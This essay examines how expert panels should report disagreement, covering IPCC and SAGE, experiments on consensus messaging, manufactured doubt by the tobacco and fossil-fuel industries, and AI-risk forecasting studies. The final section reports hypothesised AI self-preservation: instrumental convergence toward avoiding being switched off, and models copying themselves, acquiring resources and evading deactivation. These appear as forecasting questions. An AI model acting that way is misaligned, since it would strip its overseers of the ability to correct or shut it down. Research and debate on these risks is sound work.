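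One comparison suggests that seeking consensus may hide what decision-makers need to know. *Experts say the IPCC underestimated future sea level rise* (Abraham, 2013) discusses a study that asked sea-level specialists for their own projections. The 90 who took part gave a likely rise of 70 to 120 centimetres by 2100 under high emissions, compared with the IPCC's range that year of 52 to 98. But the survey and the IPCC used different people, and the specialists who replied may have been more worried than those who didn't.

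### Britain's advisers in the pandemic

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the British government took advice from its Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), whose chairs passed on a consensus view to ministers. According to the minutes for 13 March 2020, SAGE unanimously agreed that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. Ten days later the government ordered a national lockdown. It didn't publish the minutes until the end of May.

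The public inquiry into the pandemic published its first report, on how well the country had prepared, in July 2024. It found that ministers had not received a broad enough range of scientific opinion and had not challenged the advice they did get. Advisers lacked the freedom to express dissent, faced too little outside challenge, and often fell into groupthink, where members of a close group stop questioning their shared assumptions. The country had prepared mainly for influenza. The inquiry recommended using red teams, groups of outsiders who challenge the official plan.

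These criticisms concern the whole advisory system before 2020, of which SAGE was one part. The second report, in November 2025, covered the crisis itself and was more favourable to SAGE. The inquiry credited SAGE with high-quality advice at great speed, and said that the government had limited its usefulness by failing to set clear objectives. It recommended recruiting experts openly and publishing technical advice early. It criticised the four UK governments most harshly, calling their response "too little, too late". It cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave.

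Groupthink differs from consensus-seeking because it can leave no disagreement to map. If the members of SAGE really were unanimous on 13 March, a map of their views would have shown ministers a single position. American intelligence agencies had the same problem in 2002 when they assessed Iraq's supposed chemical weapons. When all the advisers share a mistake, a government needs different advisers or a way for outsiders to object. Keeping SAGE's minutes secret for two months made it hard for outsiders to object.

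If some members had private doubts but let the minutes record them as agreeing, consensus-seeking would be to blame after all. The minutes don't show whether this happened, because SAGE didn't publish what each member thought before the discussion.

### How the IPCC changed its reports

Defenders of consensus can reply that a panel may agree on a statement about extremes. The IPCC has moved in that direction.

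In 2010, after the errors in the 2007 report became public, the United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The reviewers kept consensus but wanted authors to document that they had considered a range of scientific views, and review editors to make sure that chapters reflected genuine controversies. O'Reilly and colleagues recount that the reviewers found different standards for uncertainty across the IPCC's three working groups and recommended that all three grade evidence and agreement. The guidance that followed also encouraged authors to describe the full range of possible outcomes, including unlikely ones that matter to people managing risks.

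In its 2021 report, the IPCC projected a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 under very high emissions. It could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, or 5 metres by 2150, and gave these figures low confidence. Such a rise might happen if ice shelves break up early, the glaciers behind them speed up, and tall coastal ice cliffs collapse under their own weight. The figures came partly from an expert elicitation and partly from a model that includes collapsing cliffs, which many specialists doubt. The 2-metre figure appears in the report's summary, which government delegates approved line by line.

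The authors only had to agree that nobody could exclude a 2-metre rise, not that it was likely, so a sceptic about collapsing cliffs could accept the statement. This is much closer to a map of disagreement than the 2007 summary was. An engineer can use the likely range to design an ordinary sea wall, and can check what a 2-metre rise would do to a coastal nuclear power station.

The case weakens the claim that consensus must hide extremes, though the change from the 2007 summary to the 2021 one took 14 years. The 2013 report stated with medium confidence that a collapse in Antarctica would add no more than several tenths of a metre to sea level this century. The 2021 report no longer gave that limit, but readers of its summary still can't see how many authors took the 2-metre case seriously or what observation would make the others do so.

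O'Reilly also sees a drawback in the guidance that made this possible, because knowledge that doesn't fit its scales, such as an anthropologist's study of one community, is less likely to count as a key finding. Some delegations, especially Saudi Arabia's, have used demands for calibrated wording to slow the approval of summaries.

### A comparison that would settle it

All these cases come from people who already knew, or believed, that something had gone wrong. Nobody collects the cases in which a panel reached consensus and was right to leave out a minority's fears. And no one can rerun the 2007 report with the same scientists and models but no need to agree.

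Researchers could run that comparison on smaller questions. They would recruit many panels and ask each to estimate a quantity that will become known within a few years, such as the extent of Arctic sea ice or the number of cases in an epidemic. Each member would first privately write down a range. Half the panels, chosen at random, would then write a consensus statement, and the other half would map their disagreement. Both halves would have the same evidence, time and scope, so neither missing models nor a narrow remit could explain a difference in the results.

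Officials who had seen only the finished text would then give the range of outcomes they thought possible and choose between precautions. If consensus hides what they need to know, outcomes should fall outside their ranges more often when they read consensus statements than when they read maps of disagreement. If the outcome fell inside the officials' ranges 90 per cent of the time with maps and 70 per cent with consensus statements, the researchers would need about 60 panels of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to penalise needlessly wide ranges, because an official who thinks anything is possible will give a range that always contains the outcome but will spend far too much on sea walls.

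If the experts' private ranges included the outcome but the consensus statement didn't, the need to agree probably caused the omission. If the private ranges also excluded it, the experts were wrong before they met, and changing how they report wouldn't have helped.

The IPCC could do part of this without an experiment. If chapter teams sealed the private estimates that its guidance recommends and published them a few years after the report, readers could compare what the authors believed with what they signed.

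## Does publishing disagreement weaken trust or invite manufactured doubt?

A panel that publishes its disagreements takes two risks. Readers may trust the panel less or stop believing its main finding, and people who want to delay a decision may quote two dissenters as if they spoke for half the profession. Psychologists have run dozens of experiments relevant to the first risk. The best evidence on the second is the history of tobacco and climate policy.

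### Telling people that scientists agree

Many of the experiments test the effect of telling people that 97 per cent of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change. The theory behind them comes from *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015). The theory predicts that people who learn how widely scientists agree will become surer that climate change is real and that humans are causing it, will worry about it more, and will then want more done about it.

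They surveyed 1,104 Americans online, before and after most read one of eleven versions of the message. A control group read none. Readers' average estimate of scientific agreement started at about 67 per cent and rose by 12.8 percentage points more than the control group's. The effect on support for action was much smaller and came entirely through the other beliefs. Multiplying the published coefficients along each path from the message to support gives a rise of about half a point on a 100-point scale.

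Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, reanalyzed the same data in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017). He reported that people who read the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action.

A bigger experiment partly addressed his point. For *The gateway belief model* (2019), van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach recruited 6,301 Americans who matched the national population on age, education and several other characteristics. Half read the 97 per cent sentence and half sorted words. Estimates of scientific agreement rose by 16.8 percentage points among the readers and 0.6 among the word-sorters. On a seven-point scale, support for action rose by 0.11 points among the readers and 0.03 among the word-sorters.

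Psychologists express such results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. In this experiment, d was 0.88 for perceived agreement and 0.09 for support for action. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader would show a bigger rise in perceived agreement than a randomly chosen word-sorter 73 per cent of the time. For support for action, the figure would be just under 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

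Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, repeated the test online with 10,527 people, about two-thirds of whom had degrees. These volunteers didn't represent their countries, and only nine of them were Lebanese. The effects were smaller than in the American experiment:

| What people were asked about | United States, 2019 (d) | 27 countries, 2024 (d) |
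|---|---|---|
| How many climate scientists agree | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Whether climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Whether humans are causing it | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| How much it worries them | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Support for action | 0.09 | 0.02 |

In a third group, Večkalov and her colleagues added that 88 per cent of surveyed IPCC authors consider climate change a crisis. This changed neither worry nor support for action. They suggest that 88 per cent may not be high enough to persuade people.

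None of the three experiments tested whether the message changed anyone's trust in scientists. Večkalov and her colleagues asked about trust, but only to see who responded to the message. Distrustful people corrected their estimates more, probably because they had started further from 97 per cent.

The experiments also compared a statement of consensus with no statement, not with a map of disagreement. A panel can conclude from them that announcing its agreement will change people's beliefs about expert opinion but barely change what they want the government to do.

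### Telling people that scientists disagree

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, gathered 68 experiments with 38,947 participants and sorted them by the kind of uncertainty that people read about:

- Disagreement: experts or studies contradict each other.
- Numbers: a finding comes with a range or a probability, such as "a 65 per cent chance".
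- Gaps: researchers don't yet know something and need to study it.
- Provisional knowledge: any finding may change as science advances.

They called an effect negative if people believed the message less, found it less credible or became less willing to follow its advice. Their summary lists 17 entries with negative effects for disagreement among experts and none with positive effects. For uncertainty expressed as numbers, it lists seven entries with positive effects and none with negative ones. Disclosing gaps in knowledge had mixed effects, and few researchers had tested the effect of describing knowledge as provisional.

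These counts combine belief with trust, though one can change without the other. One set of experiments in the review, by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, did measure trust in the source. Expressing uncertainty in words reduced that trust slightly, but expressing it in numbers did not.

The pattern is less certain than the count of 17 to nil suggests. Gustafson and Rice counted significant results without estimating the average effect size, and they warn that many of the samples were very small. *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (2019), their own experiment with 2,247 Americans, found that disagreement had some negative effects on the topic of climate change, but none on the labelling of genetically modified food or the hazards of machinery.

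A negative effect also isn't always bad. Suppose people in the town read that the dam is unlikely to fail, then learn that two of the eight estimates are near 20 per cent. If they become less sure that the dam is safe, an experimenter would record a negative effect, although they are now better informed. A fall in belief shows that a message misled people only if the message made the experts seem more divided than they were.

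Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) ran the experiment closest to the dam panel's problem, reported in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*. They varied the share of experts who agreed, using figures such as 60, 80 and 98 per cent, and found that even modest dissent lowered support for environmental policy. Six of the eight dam panel members who gave a figure agree (75 per cent), so publishing the split might well weaken support for whatever the majority's estimate implies.

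Gustafson and Rice found that more agreement raised support only among people who already trusted scientists. It lowered support among people who didn't, perhaps because near-unanimity looked to them like collusion. Governments often most need to persuade this second group.

### False balance

Journalists create false balance when they give two sides similar space even though hardly any experts support one of them. Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke tested its effect using the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. People who read both sides became less sure that vaccines were safe and more likely to think that experts disagreed. In a later experiment, Clarke and colleagues told readers where the weight of evidence lay, and those readers saw scientists as more certain and less divided.

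This suggests that a panel can prevent false balance by printing how many experts hold each view. But the numbers may not be enough, according to another experiment that van der Linden and colleagues cite. Derek Koehler told people how many economists were on each side of various questions, and some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at distinguishing questions on which economists nearly all agreed from questions that divided them, even though they could see the numbers. A map that gives each position its own paragraph could have the same effect, especially on readers who can't judge the paragraphs for themselves.

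The dam panel could instead publish only a range, 1 to 20 per cent. Readers would probably react better to this, since people seem to dislike conflict between experts more than vagueness. But a bare range leaves out the experts' reasons and the dye test, so the panel could give the range first and the positions below it. Nobody in this literature seems to have tested a document like that, with the number of experts holding each position, their reasons and a test that could settle the disagreement. Most of the experiments used short texts such as news stories.

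### Tests on officials

All these experiments recruited members of the public. At the 2015 Paris climate summit, Valentina Bosetti and colleagues instead asked negotiators and other policymakers to forecast global warming by 2100, showed them what climate models predicted, and asked again. They published the results in *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* (2017).

The policymakers gave the models less weight than their own earlier beliefs. They moved further towards the models when they saw each model's estimate as well as the overall range. Business students who took the same test moved more than the policymakers did, and the format made no difference to them.

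This is modest evidence for showing officials separate estimates, and a reason not to assume that they react as other people do. But the experiment used estimates from climate models, whereas the two groups of engineers dispute each other's reasoning. It also measured belief, not trust or choice of policy.

Researchers also measure uncertainty in so many ways that their results are hard to combine. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) covers 58 studies and lists 68 different measures.

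The experiments also mostly record reactions within minutes or days, before anyone knows who was right. If the dam failed in year twelve, a panel that had called failure "unlikely" might lose far more trust than one that had published the estimate of 20 per cent and the reasons for it. An experiment could test this by telling officials the outcome and then asking how much they would trust the same panel again.

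### How companies manufactured doubt

Manufactured dissent is disagreement that someone produces or exaggerates to delay action, when research gives little ground for it. American tobacco companies worked out the method in the 1950s. In December 1953, after several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the companies met and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The next month they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to help pay for research into the link and set up a committee to fund it.

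Some of the scientists who took the money did good work, but much of it was about other possible causes of disease, such as heredity and stress. The companies could point to it as proof that the question was still open, without having to show that smoking was safe. A 1969 internal memo at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson included the words "Doubt is our product." In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public.

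In the 1990s many companies that sold or burned fossil fuels did much the same through the Global Climate Coalition, which publicly disputed the evidence for human-caused warming. In 1995 the coalition's own technical advisers wrote in a draft paper that the basic science of the greenhouse effect was well established and that the contrarian theories were unconvincing. The coalition dropped the passage about those theories from the final version.

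In a 2002 memo, the Republican strategist Frank Luntz advised politicians to "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the debate". He believed voters would change their views on global warming if they thought scientists had settled the matter. Ding, Maibach and colleagues (2011) found some evidence for this in a national survey. Their paper, *Support for climate policy and societal action are linked to perceptions*, reported that Americans who thought scientists disagreed were less likely to support climate policy.

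The experiments suggest that Luntz overrated what one message can do. If reading that 97 per cent of scientists agree raises support for action by a d of 0.09 or less, a single article denying that consensus probably won't lower support much. But the campaigns repeated the denial for decades. They also targeted legislators, and a legislator who already wants to vote against a bill can justify the vote by quoting a single expert.

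### The Climate Working Group

In 2025 the US Department of Energy produced dissent itself, through a Climate Working Group it secretly set up that March. Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose all five members, who were known critics of mainstream climate science: the climate scientists John Christy, Judith Curry and Roy Spencer, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick. The same year, the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026).

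The group gave its report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in May, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. The public learned of it on 29 July, when the Energy Department released *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. The five authors argued that the effects of emissions on the American climate would probably be milder than many scientists believe. On the day of the release, the EPA proposed to rescind its 2009 "endangerment finding" that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. Federal limits on emissions depended on that finding.

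More than 85 climate scientists replied in September with a rebuttal of about 450 pages. Andrew Dessler, who helped organise it, writes in *The Fix is Still In* (2026) that they found selective quotation, omission of contrary results and simple errors. For example, the group they were rebutting had reproduced a figure from Zeke Hausfather's study of old temperature projections to cast doubt on climate models. Hausfather objected that the study as a whole had found the models accurate.

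The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, also responded in September. They paid for their own review of the evidence published since 2009. Their committee concluded that the EPA's original finding had been accurate, that stronger evidence now supported it, and that the harm from greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute. Their consensus report addressed the endangerment finding but did not answer the working group claim by claim, so readers who wanted to know what was wrong with a particular page had to look in the longer rebuttal.

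Two campaigning organisations, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, had already sued. A 1972 law requires federal advisory committees to include balanced viewpoints and meet in public, as S&P Global explained in *Environmental groups challenge climate study used to justify endangerment finding repeal* (2025). The government argued that the law didn't apply, because the group had only met to exchange facts and information with an official.

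Judge William Young rejected that argument on 17 September 2025, but he refused an injunction because the plaintiffs had already commented on the report and could challenge any final EPA rule that relied on it. The administration said that month it had disbanded the group. But the plaintiffs complained in *Court Orders Trump Administration to Release Records of Secret Group* that the administration was still using the report and that the group's members were still at work.

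By December the government had stopped contesting the violation, and Young ordered it to hand over the group's records. In January 2026 he made it release 19 disputed emails in full, including the names of people who had reviewed the draft. His final judgment, on 30 January, declared that the department and Wright had broken the law. He treated disclosure of the records as the remedy and dismissed the EPA from the case.

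The plaintiffs had also wanted an order to stop the government from using the report, but they didn't get one. Young ruled on how the department had set up the group, not on whether its science was right. In February 2026 the EPA rescinded the endangerment finding, relying mainly on a legal argument about what the Clean Air Act allows. In November Dessler wrote that one of the report's five authors had told him about a revised version responding to the criticism.

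### Can anyone identify bad-faith dissent?

The philosophers of science Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann doubt that anyone can reliably tell harmful dissent from useful dissent. In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), they examine several proposed tests and find that each would flag some useful dissent or miss some harmful dissent.

Motive is an unreliable test for manufactured doubt because motives are hard to see and often mixed. Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, disputed the link between smoking and cancer in the late 1950s. He took consulting fees from the tobacco industry and smoked a pipe, yet he seems to have believed what he wrote. Knowing whether a dissenter is paid or sincere also doesn't establish whether they are right.

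The Climate Working Group shows that a motive test can settle little, even with a court order to open the emails. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Condemns Climate Working Group Sham* (2026), the House Science Committee's Democrats said the emails were full of examples of ideological bias. The Democrats oppose the administration, and biased people can still be sincere. Several of the five critics Wright chose had defended similar views for many years and probably believed them. His choice is better evidence of his aims than of whether they were sincere.

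Another test is how dissenters behave. The philosopher Helen Longino argues that criticism helps a research community only if critics share some of its standards and respond to criticism of their own views. De Melo-Martín and Intemann reply that the standards are often part of the dispute, and that each side tends to think the other isn't listening. For example, physiologists who believed that no bacterium could live in the stomach might have said that Barry Marshall wasn't listening.

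Dessler proposes a version that is easier to check. He wants the working group to reply to its critics point by point and an independent editor to judge whether the replies answer the criticisms, much as editors do at scientific journals and review editors do at the IPCC. The original report fails this test, whatever its authors' motives were, because the department fought to keep the reviewers' names secret and nobody independent had the power to hold the report back. Passing the test would show that the authors had dealt with their critics properly, but they could still be wrong.

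Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed a third test in 2015, based on inductive risk. They argue that dissent damages research when four conditions hold together:

1. Wrongly rejecting the accepted view would do serious harm.
2. The dissenting research breaks the field's established standards.
3. The dissenters try harder to avoid errors that cost producers money than errors that harm the public.
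4. The producers and the public are largely different people.

The first and last conditions clearly hold for the working group. If the five authors are wrong, people all over the world will suffer from heat and floods, while the cost of unnecessary regulation would fall first on companies that sell or burn fossil fuels. The third condition plausibly holds, since the authors gave much more attention to the possibility that scientists had overstated the danger than to the opposite error. But all of this would be equally true of a careful paper arguing that warming will be mild. Only the second condition separates good dissent from bad, and deciding whether it holds takes the sort of expert judgement that the two sides dispute, which Dessler and his colleagues needed 450 pages to set out in arguing that it did.

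Even a fairly accurate test for manufactured dissent can do damage, because most of the dissents it flags may be honest. Suppose a panel receives 100 dissents, of which 10 are manufactured. Its test catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the honest ones. It will flag 8 manufactured dissents and 18 honest ones. If industry had produced half of the 100, the test would flag 40 manufactured dissents and 10 honest ones. The test is therefore more useful in a field like tobacco research in 1970 than in one where nobody has organised a campaign.

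De Melo-Martín and Intemann also fear that honest scientists will keep quiet if colleagues may label them as deniers. They would rather institutions earn the public's trust and argue openly about the values behind a policy than try to identify bad dissenters. This is good advice for a university, but a panel with 40 pages still has to decide what to include.

The panel can make that decision without judging anyone's character by testing claims one at a time. For each claim, it can check whether the sources support the dissenters' use of them, whether the dissenters have dealt with the main contrary results, and whether someone independent has checked their answers to criticism. Knowing who chose and paid the dissenters should affect how closely the panel checks a claim, but not its verdict on it.

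Some of the working group's claims would pass, such as its argument that certain climate models run too hot. Many mainstream climate scientists accept this, and the IPCC gave the hottest models less weight in 2021. The group's use of Hausfather's figure would fail at the first question. A panel that accepted or rejected the five authors' claims as a group would get one of these wrong.

### Would a map resist misuse better than silence?

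Fisher's case suggests how a map of disagreement might work. He proposed that a gene might make people both want to smoke and develop lung cancer. Tobacco companies could use this idea in advertisements and in court, and a health panel that ignored it would have let them say that scientists had no answer to it.

In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered the genetic argument by pointing out that cigarette smokers developed lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers. If smoking had no effect and a gene explained the whole difference, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. So if 10 per cent of non-smokers carried it, at least 90 per cent of smokers would have to. Nobody had found a gene that came close. Researchers could also compare identical twins of whom only one smoked to see which died first.

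A panel could have put all of this in a short paragraph:

> Nearly all specialists who have studied the question conclude that smoking causes lung cancer. A few, including the statistician Ronald Fisher, who advises the tobacco industry, suggest that a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer. Such a gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, and no one has found one. Studies of identical twins would test the idea.

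Setting out the grounds for a weak view is often the quickest way to show that it is weak. A company could still quote Fisher, but any journalist who looked up the paragraph would learn how few experts agreed with him, who paid him and why his idea was unlikely.

Leaving out a dissent lets campaigners argue that the panel suppressed it, as Edward Calabrese still says of the geneticists of 1956. The Climate Working Group's official task was to provide a "balanced" view that would challenge the consensus, which implied that no one had considered the objections before. IPCC authors already have to answer their reviewers in public, but that didn't stop Wright from appointing the group. A minister who can replace one set of experts with another doesn't need to misquote a report. In 2025, a law about how governments appoint advisers had some effect as a defence, as did a 450-page response that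 scientists wrote in a month.

A map can also mislead people who see only one line of it. Koehler's participants made mistakes even when they could see the numbers, so layout matters. The panel should state what nearly everyone agrees on before it describes the dispute, and should put the number of dissenters in the same sentence as their view, so that anyone who quotes the view alone has to cut the sentence. It could also warn readers how someone might misuse the dissent. John Cook and colleagues found in 2017 that explaining a misleading technique, such as false balance, to people before they encountered it could cancel its effect.

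Sometimes it is better for the panel not to answer a claim. If a retired surveyor prints a pamphlet claiming that the dam will fail because of the phases of the moon, and nobody has read it, answering him would only give him an audience. Once the local paper has run the story and the mayor has asked about it, the panel should say in two sentences why he is wrong.

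## What AI experts disagree about, and why

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, considers it effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the two. They are extreme cases, but even careful forecasters who have studied the same arguments can give estimates that differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

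### The 2026 Delphi study

The newest large study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), is a Delphi survey, so the experts answered anonymously and could revise their answers between rounds. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three.

The experts considered 24 risks, each rating only those they knew about. For each risk they spread 100 points across five levels of harm that AI might do by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies carry on as now, and again on the assumption that they take practical, cost-effective precautions. The experts' average chances of catastrophe included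 these:

| Risk | Carrying on as now | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition to build AI fast | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes. Their central estimates mostly clustered around "substantial" harm, but they differed sharply over how many points to put on "catastrophic". This split was wider for dangerous capabilities, unintended goals and concentration of power than for risks such as cybercrime. Saeri and colleagues explain that experts can start from past losses to estimate cybercrime, but have no past cases for the other three.

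An average can't show a split like this. It would be 21.5 per cent if every expert gave a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe, but also if 40 per cent of them said 50 per cent and the rest said 2.5 per cent. The published margin of error for dangerous capabilities, 17 to 26 per cent, describes how precisely the researchers know the average, not how far apart the experts' answers are. The researchers have put their data online, so a government could look up the individual answers.

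To qualify, people needed two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI lab or a policy institute, or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. Some nominated themselves. A researcher who thinks the subject is overblown is unlikely to have written three papers on it, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may worry more than others in the field. They also note that forecasters in an earlier tournament put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. But those forecasters were considering events that kill about 800 million people, so the gap comes partly from how catastrophe was defined.

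### Asking different groups the same question

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies how well people predict events, ran that earlier tournament. It now runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions).

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the questions, about half the spread in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. A minister who knew which expert to trust would therefore still face about half the spread. Most of the forecasts also implied much slower progress than the heads of AI companies describe when they talk about imminent superintelligence, so a panel of chief executives would have produced different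 forecasts.

Small changes in a question can also give a misleading impression of what experts believe. In one question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress. According to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its report after readers pointed out that it had confused predictions of how the panel would judge progress with the probability of each scenario.

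The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in an April and May 2026 survey, the panel's experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have more impact than they had nine months earlier.

Agreement about the pace of progress doesn't guarantee agreement about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the two groups often agreed about short-term developments in AI but gave very different chances of disaster by 2100:

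| Outcome caused by AI by 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a newer round in which experts, superforecasters and the general public estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of people, first from any cause and then directly from AI. Because all three groups answered questions with the same wording, readers can see how much the answer depends on who gives it.

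### AI as a tool or as an agent

Field chose experts very differently from the Delphi team. Anyone who had worked in machine learning for a year after graduating or had published a peer-reviewed paper could take part, whether or not they had ever studied catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Academics made up two-thirds of the sample and safety researchers 9 per cent (about ten people). Most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship in Cambridge.

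The answers formed two clusters. People who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that we can always switch it off and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. A second group thought of advanced AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. These are the average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
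|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Human-beating AI scientists are too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

A panel looking for consensus might choose the last statement, since 77 per cent of the sample agreed with it. But 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both.

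Many respondents didn't know the ideas behind the worry. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off. Some 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. A third said the same of the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with these ideas, and Field suggests starting by explaining them.

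But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so their worry may have come before their knowledge. The safety researchers also knew less about some standard machine-learning concepts, so each side could accuse the other of ignorance. If ignorance were the main cause of the disagreement, weeks of reading and argument should bring the sides closer.

### Eight weeks of argument

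The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried this in April and May 2023. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to look for the sources of their disagreement and for tests that both accept. Their peer-reviewed journal article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in 2025.

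The team recruited eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, who in the 2022 tournament had each put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the team expected them to put the chance above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, helped find this second group.

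The sceptics began with a reading list on the dangers of AI. Members of both groups then argued on an online forum and had a video call with an opponent every two weeks, where they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

All 22 estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for at least a million years.

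| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the five-point fall in the concerned group's estimate had little to do with the sceptics. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of those said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, just before the project began.

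Both groups could describe the other's best arguments well, so ignorance doesn't explain their disagreement. But few of these sceptics were machine-learning researchers, so ignorance might still explain part of the disagreement Field found. The academics in Field's survey might have changed their minds more after 80 hours of reading.

### Scoring a crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them things that might happen by 2030. They tried 33 of these as quick questions of about ten minutes each, and gave four questions about an hour each.

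A good crux needs a fair chance of happening and must change someone's estimate if it does. In one of the examples that Rosenberg and colleagues give, a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent. She sees a 35 per cent chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate of catastrophe will rise to 28 per cent, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7 per cent. The crux scores

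0.35 × D(28%, 20%) + 0.65 × D(15.7%, 20%) ≈ 0.0045,

where D measures how far she has moved from her old estimate q to her new estimate p:

D(p, q) = p log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)).

The logarithms are base 10 and give small probabilities more weight than subtraction would. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score 0.217, so the crux gives her about 2 per cent of the most she could learn.

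A second score measures how far apart two people would be once they knew the answer to a crux. The crux that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The median concerned participant put the chance at 25 per cent and the median sceptic at 1 per cent.

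To show the size of the effect, the researchers ranked every pairing of a sceptic with a concerned participant and took the one in the middle. These are that pair's estimates of catastrophe:

| Situation | Sceptic | Concerned | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| METR doesn't find them | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

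This pair's combined estimate of the chance of such a finding is 22 per cent, so their expected gap is

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points.

Resolving one of the best cruxes that 22 people could find in two months would narrow the pair's gap by about one percentage point, or 5 per cent. The two would move further apart if METR found the abilities. They would come closer only if METR had not found them by 2030, because the concerned participant would then worry less. The median sceptic would react more strongly to the finding than the sceptic in this pair, raising their estimate from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent, but considers the finding very unlikely.

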